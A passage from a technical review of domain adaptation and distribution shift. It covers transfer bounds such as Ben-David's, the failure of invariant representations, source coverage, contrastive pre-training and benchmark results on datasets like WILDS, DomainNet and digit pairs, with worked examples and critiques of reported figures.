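Researchers computed the cosine distance between the vectors for the source and shifted test sets in nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data. They compared these distances with the average drop in accuracy across the models evaluated in TableShift. The drops ranged from 1.9 points for predicting unemployment to 35.2 points for predicting pupils' answers in an online tutoring system.

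| Dataset representation | Rank correlation with accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| TabMF, built on TabICL | 0.933 |
| TabMF, built on TabPFN | 0.917 |
| TabICL without further training | 0.850 |
| PyMFE (hand-designed statistics) | 0.733 |
| Dataset2Vec | 0.617 |
| TabPFN without further training | 0.583 |
| Neural Statistician | −0.150 |

Nine tasks are very few for such a comparison. Swapping four pairs of neighbouring tasks in a perfect ranking would give a correlation of 0.933, and one more such swap can account for the difference between 0.933 and 0.917. A rough 95% interval around 0.933 runs from 0.7 to 0.99, which includes the results for the untrained TabICL encoder and the hand-designed statistics. The three smallest drops are also within 0.7 points of one another, so their order may be partly chance. Kamel and colleagues decline to rank the encoders on this test.

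Their encoder also requires target labels, which let it respond to concept shift. No measure of unlabelled embeddings can do this reliably. But anyone with a labelled target sample can test their own classifier on it, so the method is most useful for comparing many datasets before training any model.

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, proposes a measure that needs no target labels, the Feature Overlap Rate:

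FOR = E_t [ ‖Proj_F t‖² / ‖t‖² ].

Here t is a target embedding, F is the span of the source embeddings (all their weighted sums), and Proj_F t is the part of t that lies in F. The formula resembles the projection ratio of Kang and colleagues, but it takes directions from the source embeddings instead of a layer's weights.

The literal definition of FOR is of little use with an ordinary dataset. Once the source contains 768 linearly independent examples, they span the whole space of a 768-coordinate embedding, and FOR is 1 for every possible target. Gao's experiments avoid this by keeping only the principal components that explain 95% of the source variance, but the result then depends on that cutoff. FOR also ignores movement within the retained directions, so it would be 1 in both cases of the example on a line.

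The accompanying theory has a more serious problem. It bounds the target error by the source error plus several terms, one of them proportional to 1 − FOR. The proof first obtains √(1 − FOR) and then replaces it with 1 − FOR, which is smaller when FOR is between 0 and 1. At a FOR of 0.78, for instance, this replaces 0.47 with 0.22. Gao calls the linear form a simplification and the square root the tighter bound, but the linear form doesn't follow from the proof, because a term in an upper bound can only be replaced by one at least as large.

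Gao's experiments cover six pairs of language tasks. For each pair, Gao trained the language model BERT on one task and tested it on the other without further training, then fitted straight lines across the pairs to predict the resulting "transfer risk". The predictors included FOR and Effective Task Complexity (ETC), which is the entropy of the cluster sizes in the target embeddings. Gao reports R², the share of the variation in risk that each line explains, but fitting the same lines to the six published values gives different results.

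| Predictor | R² as reported | R² from the published values |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| MMD | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| FOR | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ETC | 0.63 | 0.96 |

In the published values, the Wasserstein distance predicts risk almost as well as FOR, which contradicts the paper's claim that classical distances fail. The ETC values also raise doubt. Gao uses as many clusters as there are target labels, and the entropy of two clusters cannot exceed 1 bit, but three of the four values for tasks with two labels are between 1.04 and 1.18.

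The high R² values are also weaker evidence than they look, because the two highest risks both belong to the same target task, for which Gao measured risk as one minus a correlation instead of as a classification error. Any quantity that sets that task apart from the others will appear to predict risk. A convincing test would need many more pairs, all scored the same way, including some with encoders whose training had already reduced the gap.

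## Must source and target overlap for a representation to transfer?

Source and target do not have to overlap for a representation to transfer. A classifier trained on source embeddings can work on target embeddings that lie far from them, and it can fail even when the two occupy exactly the same region. There was a hint of this in the results of Haeusser and colleagues, where the network with by far the largest MMD also had the lowest target error. Learning theory explains why this happens and what else must be assumed to guarantee transfer.

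"Overlap" can mean either of two conditions. Source and target match if their embeddings have the same distribution, so that no domain classifier can distinguish them better than chance. The source covers the target if source embeddings occur wherever target embeddings do, though perhaps in different proportions. If the source includes patients of all ages and the target is a hospital that treats only elderly patients, the two don't match, but the source may well cover the target.

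### The Ben-David bound

Most of the theory builds on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2010. For a family H of two-class classifiers, let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of classifier h on source and target. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the bound as

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

The joint error λ is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H can reach. The divergence d_HΔH resembles the H-divergence, but it compares the domains by how often two classifiers disagree:

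d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 max_{h, h′ ∈ H} | Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′] |.

To derive the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ, and let ε_T(h, h*) be the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.

1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), because wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong.

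Substituting each line into the one before it gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data, and the divergence from unlabelled data, but needs target labels to estimate λ. The earlier number-line example shows what λ contributes. The source classes are at 0 and 4, and H contains every classifier with a single boundary. The table gives results for the classifier with its boundary at 2.

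| Term | Case one: target A at 3, B at 7 | Case two: both at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Joint error λ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bound on target error | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Actual target error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In case one, λ is 0 because a boundary at 3.5 classifies both domains perfectly, and the bound is exact. In case two, the target classes have mixed, so every classifier gets half the target wrong. The bound is useless there because it exceeds 1.

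With finite samples the bound becomes much looser. Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled examples per domain adds

4 √( (2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m ),

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear classifiers on 768-coordinate embeddings, V is 769. With 10,000 examples per domain and δ = 5%, the extra term is about 4.9, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 45 million examples per domain. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a forecast of accuracy.

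### Matching embeddings with opposite labels

Many adaptation methods train an encoder to reduce the source error and the divergence together, and rely on λ staying small. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which minimizing both gives the highest possible target error.

Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0) and belong to class 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2) and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0.

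Now let an encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of embeddings are then uniform on (0, 1), and every measure of the distance between them is zero. But the source embeddings in class 1 are those above 1/2, while the target embeddings in class 1 are those below 1/2. The source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both have the embedding 0.8, and they belong to different classes. Whatever a classifier predicts at 0.8, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same holds at every other point, so for every classifier

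ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

The encoder has reduced the divergence to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, so a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

Another encoder could map each target input x to 2 − x. The target embeddings would again be uniform on (0, 1), but the source and target classes would now agree, so a classifier that is perfect on the source would also be perfect on the target. Unlabelled data can't distinguish the two encoders.

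Nearest-neighbour checks would describe the failure accurately if target labels were available. The own-domain share would equal its expected value under perfect mixing. The target vote would be close to 100% because the target classes are still separate, and the source vote would be close to 0% because they are matched to the wrong source classes.

### When class proportions differ

Zhao and colleagues also proved that matching the embeddings must cause errors if the classes are not equally common in both domains. Their lower bound is

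ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²,

which holds whenever the difference in brackets is not negative. Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It compares the class proportions Y in one term and the embeddings Z in the other.

In the pneumonia detector example, 5% of patients are ill in summer and 30% in winter. The distance between these proportions is about 0.29. If the summer and winter embeddings match perfectly, the two error rates must add up to at least ½ × 0.29², or about 4%.

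Direct counting gives a stronger result. When the embeddings match, any classifier flags the same share q of patients in both seasons. Its summer error is at least the gap between q and 5%, and its winter error is at least the gap between q and 30%, so the two errors add up to at least 25%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In the interval example, both domains have the same class proportions, so their bound is 0 even though the errors add up to 1.

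They tested the idea on three datasets of digits with different class proportions, using domain-adversarial training, which trains an encoder to make a domain classifier fail. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose sharply within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, but training for too long can also reduce target accuracy for other reasons.

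In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) removed whole digit classes from the target, so the source covered the target but had different class proportions. In their examples, training on source labels alone often did better than training the encoder to match the domains.

### Two equally aligned features

Even when class proportions are equal, unlabelled data may not show which feature to keep. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. An input belongs to class 1 if x₂ is positive. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and the target fills the other two.

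Suppose the encoder can keep only one coordinate. Each coordinate is uniform on (−1, 1) in both domains, so keeping either one makes the source and target distributions match perfectly. Either one also classifies the source perfectly, because in the source x₁ is negative exactly when x₂ is positive.

| Coordinate kept | Rule learned from the source | Divergence | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
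| x₁ | class 1 if negative | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | class 1 if positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A more familiar version has a source in which every cat is indoors and every dog outdoors, and a target in which the reverse is true. The animal's shape and the setting both predict the source labels perfectly, and each has the same distribution in both domains. Only a labelled target image shows that the setting is the wrong feature.

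The example also shows why matching the domains can be risky in general. An encoder limits which classifiers are possible, because inputs with the same embedding must get the same prediction. Johansson and colleagues prove that this restriction cannot increase the divergence or decrease λ. Training can therefore improve the bound's divergence term, which developers measure, while worsening λ, which they can't measure.

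### Transfer between separate domains

The opposite case, in which a classifier transfers although the domains stay apart, occurs with real images. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pre-training in *Connect, Not Collapse*. This method makes altered copies of each image, called augmentations, by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. It then trains the encoder to give two copies of the same image similar embeddings and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

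The models were pre-trained on unlabelled images from both source and target, then fine-tuned on labelled source images. The main comparison was with domain-adversarial training using the same augmentations. This comparison covered 40 classes from DomainNet, with results averaged over 12 pairs of source and target styles. The table first gives the error of classifiers trained to distinguish two styles of the same class, or two classes in the same style. It then gives the accuracy on the target.

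| Method | Error telling domains apart | Error telling classes apart | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pre-training | 7.54% | 7.03% | 44.91% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 13.64% | 5.65% | 45.81% |

After contrastive pre-training, the domains were about as easy to tell apart as the classes, yet target accuracy was within a point of the adversarial method's. Training only on labelled source images, with the same augmentations, gave a target accuracy of 37.68%. On Living-17 and Entity-30, two benchmarks built from ImageNet, contrastive pre-training beat adversarial training by about four points.

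Neither method came close to matching the domains, so the comparison is between more and less separation. The errors correspond to proxy A-distances of about 1.70 and 1.45, where 2 is complete separation. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned both the encoder and the head, so the final embeddings may have differed somewhat from the pre-trained ones.

### The clock-and-butterfly example

Shen and colleagues explain the result with four inputs: a sketch of a clock, a sketch of a butterfly, and a photograph of each. Only the sketches have labels. A small crop of a clock photograph may look like a crop of a clock sketch, and augmentation can also blur the difference between a clock and a butterfly. For each pair of inputs, a weight measures how often augmentation produces both from the same original:

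- ρ if class and domain are both the same;
- α if only the domain differs;
- β if only the class differs;
- γ if both differ.

The three coordinates of the pre-trained encoder in this example correspond to the three strongest of four possible patterns. The four patterns are the eigenvectors of the matrix of weights, and each pattern's strength is its eigenvalue. The last two rows use invented weights, with ρ = 10 and β = 4.

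| | Constant | Domain | Class | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Butterfly sketch | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clock photograph | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Butterfly photograph | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strength | ρ+α+β+γ | ρ+β−α−γ | ρ+α−β−γ | ρ+γ−α−β |
| With α = 3, γ = 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| With α = 1, γ = 3 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

With α = 3 and γ = 1, the encoder drops the mixed pattern. A classifier trained on the two sketches can use only the class coordinate, because the constant and domain coordinates are the same for both. The class coordinate has the same sign for clock sketches and clock photographs, so the classifier labels both photographs correctly, even though the domain coordinate perfectly separates sketches from photographs.

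With α = 1 and γ = 3, the encoder drops the class pattern instead. The mixed pattern also separates the two sketches, but its signs are reversed for photographs, so the classifier gets both photographs wrong.

Transfer succeeds when ρ exceeds both α and β, and both α and β exceed γ. The second requirement means that augmentation should be more likely to change only the class, or only the domain, than to change both. Shen and colleagues extend the result to many classes in a random-graph model, where the target error falls as the number of images grows.

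The experiments support this explanation. Estimates of α, β and γ met the condition on both datasets. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, a formula based on α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy after allowing for the difficulty of each target, though it had two fitted parameters. A more direct test on Living-17 kept only the images that a domain classifier classified most confidently, which removed those most likely to connect the domains. Target accuracy fell by 4 to 16 points compared with random subsets of the same size.

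Shen and colleagues also report that the directions separating classes were nearly perpendicular to those separating domains, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02. This is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

The encoder had seen unlabelled target images during pre-training. The domains were also connected in the sense that crops of photographs and sketches could resemble each other even when the whole images did not. The result shows that the final embeddings need not overlap for transfer, but it may not hold for a domain absent from pre-training.

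### What coverage by the source guarantees

When source examples cover the target inputs, the argument for transfer is more direct, because a classifier can copy the labels of nearby source examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book by a different Zhao, shows that without this coverage, source data alone can't guarantee transfer. Suppose 20% of target inputs fall in a region that the source never reaches. Two target problems could have opposite labels in that region and the same labels everywhere else. A learner that sees only source data must give the same answers to both, so its error is at least 10% on one of them.

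A small distance between the source and target distributions does not guarantee that the source covers the target. Johansson and colleagues compare two example problems, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is smaller for the one with poor coverage than for the one with full coverage. They propose measuring how much more of the target than of the source falls where source data are scarce. This measure is 0.33 for the problem with poor coverage and 0 for the other.

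Their own bound on the target error has three parts:

- the source error, reweighted to give more influence to examples that are more common in the target;
- the lack of coverage;
- the information that the encoder discarded and that matters more in the target than in the source.

Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate everything except the discarded information. An invertible encoder discards none, meaning the input can be recovered from the embedding. But it can't make up for missing coverage, because distinct inputs remain distinct. In the four-quadrant example, keeping only x₁ creates full coverage but discards the coordinate that determines the class.

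A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how coverage leads to a guarantee. Suppose an embedding z has the same probability η(z) of belonging to class A in both domains, and this probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a target embedding z copies the label of a source neighbour z′ at distance r, the probability of a mistake is

η(z)(1 − η(z′)) + (1 − η(z))η(z′) ≤ 2η(z)(1 − η(z)) + Lr.

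The term 2η(z)(1 − η(z)) comes from ambiguity in the embedding and would remain even at distance zero. If the embedding determines the class, this term is zero and only Lr is left. With L = 0.1 and r = 0.5, for example, the error is then at most 5%.

Where the source covers the target, r shrinks towards zero as the source dataset grows, though it may shrink very slowly. If the embeddings vary in d independent directions, halving r takes about 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for d = 10. Where source examples are 100 times rarer, reaching the same r takes about 100 times as much source data.

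Formal results relax these assumptions. In 2014, Ben-David and Urner proved bounds for nearest-neighbour learners that require coverage but allow labels to change abruptly in a small part of the space. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) considers sources that almost cover the target, as well as class probabilities that differ between domains by up to ε. In the calculation above, such a difference would add at most ε to the error.

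Researchers now treat coverage as a matter of degree. The transfer exponent measures how quickly source data become scarce relative to target data as a ball around a target point shrinks. An exponent of 0 means that the ratio of source to target data does not fall toward zero, and a larger exponent means slower learning from the source. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that a k-NN method that adapts to the data learns almost as fast as any method can. It also finds that source and target labels together sometimes allow faster learning than either alone.

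A related technique, nearest-neighbour matching, uses source labels to estimate a classifier's error on target data. It assigns each unlabelled target example the labels of its nearest source examples, then scores the classifier against them. *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (2025) bounds the error of these estimates for data within a limited region. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) obtains the same convergence rates under milder assumptions, even when extreme values are more common in the target than in the source.

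These guarantees all require the relation between embedding and label to be at least approximately the same in source and target. They also require source examples near most target examples. Case one on the number line can meet the first requirement, since a boundary at 3.5 fits both domains. It fails the second, because even a much larger source dataset would add no points closer to 3 or 7. Matching would use the source points at 4 to label both the target A points at 3 and the target B points at 7 as B. The classifier with its boundary at 2 also labels them all B, so matching would estimate its error at 0%, when it is really 50%.

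### A shared feature map

Coverage in the input space is too much to ask of most image datasets, since a night photograph never coincides with a daytime one. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume instead that some unknown feature map connects the domains, however far apart the raw inputs are. The learner has a collection of candidate maps, at least one of which must meet three requirements:

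- **It preserves the source.** The best classifier on the features is as accurate on the source as the best classifier on the raw inputs, and a gap of width m separates the classes.
- **It brings the target close.** Every target point lands less than m/2 from some source point.
- **It unifies the labels.** Any source and target points closer than m/2 have the same best label.

Given such a map, a k-NN classifier trained only on source labels approaches the lowest possible target error as the source dataset grows. Finding the map is the hard part. In the four-quadrant example, with a small gap around each axis, the candidate maps are x₁ and x₂.

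| Requirement | Data needed to check it | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the source | labelled source | met | met |
| Brings the target close | labelled source, unlabelled target | met | met |
| Unifies the labels | labelled source and target | not met | met |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable. If some candidate meets the requirements that need no target labels but fails to unify the labels, then for every learning method there is a labelling of the target on which it fails, however much unlabelled data it has.

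The number-line example shows that the label-free checks can mislead. The source classes are 4 apart, so target points must be less than 2 from a source point to pass. Case one fails because the B points at 7 are 3 from the nearest source point, although subtracting each domain's mean would repair this case completely. Case two passes even though its target classes have mixed.

A few target labels can make a great difference. In the four-quadrant example, one labelled target point is enough to choose between x₁ and x₂, because one gives the right answer and the other the wrong one. In general, the method picks the map whose source-trained k-NN classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled target examples. The number of target labels that guarantees an error within ε of the best possible grows roughly as

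D log(n + D) / ε²,

where n is the number of source examples. D is the distance dimension, which measures how many different ways the candidate maps can rank the distances between points. For maps that keep 10 of 768 coordinates, D is at most about 96. For general linear maps of 768 coordinates, the upper bound on D is 768², or about 590,000, which would make the guarantee useless for a small labelled sample. The assumption therefore saves target labels only when the developer can narrow down the candidates beforehand.

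### What each assumption costs

| Assumption | What it costs | Can a developer check it without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Small divergence | excludes many harmless shifts | yes, with enough data and a simple family of classifiers |
| Small joint error λ | one classifier must suit both domains | no |
| Coverage | source data from every region that the target reaches | roughly, but with difficulty in many dimensions |
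| Same relation between embedding and label | the encoder must keep whatever the target labels depend on | no |
| Smoothly varying labels | nearby embeddings can't differ sharply in class | only on the source |
| Suitable augmentations | unlabelled target data during pre-training | no, because α, β and γ depend on the target classes |
| Shared feature map | a good map among a limited set of candidates | partly |

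Every guarantee in the table depends on something that unlabelled target data can't confirm. Some recent methods try to make the unconfirmed part more plausible. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on the source and disagree with it on the target. Their bound on target error is the source error plus the critic's extra disagreement on the target. Apart from sampling error, the bound holds if the true labels' extra disagreement with the original classifier is no larger than the critic's.

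In case one, a critic with its boundary at 3.5 agrees with the original classifier on the whole source and disagrees on half the target, so the bound is 50%, which equals the actual error. In the four-quadrant example with x₁, the source and target embeddings have the same distribution, so no critic can disagree with the classifier more on one than on the other. The bound would be 0%, but the actual error would be 100%. The condition is therefore hard to trust for an encoder trained to match the domains.

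Other methods let the learner decline to predict. In one model, an algorithm may reject the whole test set when it detects a shift, and in another it may reject only individual inputs. Patel, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that the two models are equivalent when nothing is assumed about the distributions. Declining to predict protects against unfamiliar inputs but not against a shift that changes only the labels.

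## How much do models lose on standard benchmarks, and how much does adaptation recover?

Researchers can't predict from theory how much accuracy a model will lose under a given shift, so they measure the loss on benchmarks whose target labels are withheld from training. The losses range from about 2 points on one TableShift task to 75 points for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. Adapting to unlabelled target data recovers about half of the loss in good cases and none in others, and can make the model worse. Replacing the encoder with a better pre-trained one often helps more.

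### What the benchmarks vary

Each benchmark keeps the task the same and changes where the data come from.

| Benchmark | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs (MNIST, USPS, SVHN) | the ten digits | handwriting or photographed house numbers |
| Office-31 | 31 object classes | Amazon product pictures, webcam, digital SLR camera |
| Office-Home | 65 object classes | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
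| VisDA-2017 | 12 object classes | synthetic images as source, real ones as target |
| DomainNet | 345 object classes | clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles, photographs, sketches |
| iWildCam | 182 animal classes | location of the camera |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of land use | year and region of the satellite image |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or no tumour | hospital that supplied the tissue |
| TableShift | the quantity to predict from a row of a table | group that the rows come from, such as a school |

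iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 belong to a collection of real-world shifts that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced in *WILDS*. In most of these benchmarks, only the list of classes is really fixed. A change of camera or style can also change how common each class is and which objects appear.

*Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) follows the usual adaptation protocol, in which each ordered pair of domains is a separate task. Office-31 therefore has 6 tasks, Office-Home has 12 and DomainNet has 30. VisDA-2017 has one, from synthetic to real images.

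The benchmarks differ greatly in size. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026) lists 2,817 Amazon images in Office-31 but only 498 from the SLR camera, so when the SLR images are the target, each one accounts for 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. VisDA-2017 has 152,409 synthetic and 55,400 real images, according to *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Results reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different data. *ProS2T* (2026) uses DomainNet-126, a subset of DomainNet with 126 classes and four of the six styles.

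### Source scores, target scores and recent results

The table gives scores for CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, after ordinary fine-tuning on the source. The last column gives the best target score in a 2026 comparison.

| Benchmark | Source | Target | Best target score in a 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro-F1 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 52.9 (FINO, DINOv3 ViT-L) |
| FMoW, accuracy | 68.6% | 40.2% | 53.3% (FINO, DINOv3 ViT-L) |
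| ImageNet and four shifted versions, accuracy | 81.3% | 59.1% | 64.6% (SAE-FT, CLIP ViT-B/16) |

The CLIP figures come from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, which proposes SAE-FT, a method that limits which features fine-tuning can change. On ImageNet, SAE-FT recovers 5.5 of the 22.2 points lost. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights does almost as well, at 64.4%. Some of the 28 points lost on FMoW would remain without any change of year, because the source score covers all regions and the target score covers only the worst one.

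*Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the two FINO results, which use a larger encoder, DINOv3 ViT-L. FINO continues the encoder's self-supervised training on unlabelled source images and their metadata. It trains the embedding to encode the region and discard the year on FMoW, and to discard the time of day on iWildCam. A small probe then learns the task from the frozen encoder's embeddings. FINO uses no target images, so it is a generalisation method rather than an adaptation method.

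Much of the improvement comes from the encoder. On iWildCam, FINO beat fine-tuned CLIP by 17.3 points, but a probe on the frozen DINOv3 encoder scored 51.4, only 1.5 points below FINO. On FMoW, the frozen encoder scored 45.0% and FINO added 8.3 points. The type of pre-training also matters. SigLIP2, an encoder of the same design that learned from images paired with text, scored only 11.3 on iWildCam when frozen, and FINO raised this to 21.4.

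Gardès and colleagues also ran k-NN checks on microscope images from the Human Protein Atlas, where the task is to locate a protein within the cell and cell type is a confounder. With FINO, k-NN identified the protein's location in 83% of validation images, compared with 4% for the original encoder. It still identified the cell type in 75%, down from 87% after self-supervised training alone. FINO also had the best target score on this dataset, so an embedding can retain considerable information about a confounder and still transfer well.

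### Accuracy on the line

Developers usually know a model's source accuracy and want to predict its target accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% source accuracy has 69% target accuracy, and one with 98% has 93%. A model with higher source accuracy therefore has higher target accuracy, and in this example it also loses fewer points, 5 instead of 15.

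The line often fit closely, with an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.996 for a replica of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for FMoW. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers on CIFAR-10 followed the same line as deep networks.

Pre-training sometimes changed the relation between source and target accuracy. Models pre-trained on ImageNet followed the same line as the others on FMoW but a different one on iWildCam, with an R² of 0.881, compared with 0.536 for models trained from scratch. A useful test of a repair is whether it raises target accuracy above what the line predicts from source accuracy. If it does not, better ordinary training might have achieved as much.

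### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a two-class task where chance accuracy is 50%, models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on tissue from a new hospital. Source accuracy was therefore almost no help in predicting accuracy there. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. The relation was also weak for some synthetic corruptions, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.

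Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where models with higher source accuracy did worse on the target. They point out that researchers who select models by source accuracy, as is commonly recommended, will then miss the models that do best on the target and may never notice the inverse relation.

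Noisy training labels combined with a misleading feature can make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on coloured MNIST digits, where colour was weakly related to the label in the source and less so in the target. Source and target accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but the relationship reversed when there was more. The same reversal appeared on a version of FMoW with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted all the noise. Early stopping could therefore help a developer who suspects both noisy labels and a misleading feature.

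A positive relation between source and target accuracy can also hide a negative one on part of the target. Suppose 70 of 100 target images are easy and 30 are hard. A better source model raises accuracy on the easy images from 60% to 80% but lowers it on the hard ones from 50% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 57% to 65%.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such subsets. Its method, OODSelect, records which models classify each target image correctly, then looks for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy correlates most negatively with source accuracy. In a chest X-ray benchmark with 71,433 target images, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up 41% of the target images for one Camelyon17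 hospital and 6% for PACS, a benchmark of drawings and photographs.

A search like this could find negative correlations by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and checked them with others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero. The selected subsets also had recognisable content, and those from wildlife photographs tended to contain partly hidden animals and infrared images. But the method needs target labels and many trained models, so a hospital can't use it to identify which new patients are at risk.

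Methods that predict target accuracy without labels have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that they fail on datasets where a subgroup's attribute is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the class. On subgroups without such correlations, formed by treating each class of PACS separately, average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance were between 0.64 and 0.79.

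### Domain-adversarial training

This method trains an encoder to classify the source well while making source and target embeddings hard to tell apart. Its loss has two parts:

L = (average cross-entropy of the class predictions on the source) − λ · (average cross-entropy of the domain predictions on source and target).

The domain predictions come from a domain classifier, and λ sets how much they count. Each training step has four parts:

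1. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch of source and target images.
2. The head predicts the classes of the source images, and the domain classifier predicts where every image came from.
3. The domain classifier changes its weights to predict the domains better.
4. The encoder and head change their weights to reduce L, so the encoder makes the domain predictions worse.

With equal numbers of examples from both domains, a domain classifier that can only guess has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. One backward pass can update both the classifier and the encoder. Gardès and colleagues explain that the program reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

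*An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024) tests a variant called ADDA on all six digit pairs. ADDA first trains an encoder and head on the source and freezes them. It then trains a separate target encoder until a domain classifier cannot distinguish its embeddings from the source embeddings. The last column shows the gain divided by the difference between source accuracy and unadapted target accuracy.

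| Source → target | Source accuracy | Target, unadapted | Target, adapted | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 98.8% | 43.1% | 68.9% | 46% |
| USPS → MNIST | 95.2% | 57.3% | 76.6% | 51% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 86.9% | 57.1% | 69.1% | 40% |
| SVHN → USPS | 86.9% | 59.7% | 60.6% | 3% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 98.8% | 23.7% | 32.9% | 12% |
| USPS → SVHN | 95.2% | 25.7% | 25.4% | none |

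The method worked best when adapting between the two sets of handwritten digits. Accuracy was hard to recover when house numbers were the target, but comparing that result with source accuracy is a little unfair, because even a network trained on labelled house numbers reached only 86.9%.

These results are also modest for the benchmark. Haeusser and colleagues' associative method reached about 98% on SVHN → MNIST in 2017, and their network already scored 69% before adaptation. Choi and colleagues used the same training length for every pair and say that some pairs probably needed more. The figures therefore describe one implementation and don't show the most that adversarial training can achieve.

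Source accuracy also fell after adaptation, from 86.9% to 36.6% for SVHN → MNIST. This matters only if the developer discards the source encoder, which ADDA leaves unchanged. If an image's domain is known, the system can use the matching encoder.

Adversarial training can repair displacement if it matches the right classes, but the proofs in the previous section show that it can also match the wrong classes perfectly. It does not reliably restore lost class separation, because no term in the training objective encourages the target classes to separate.

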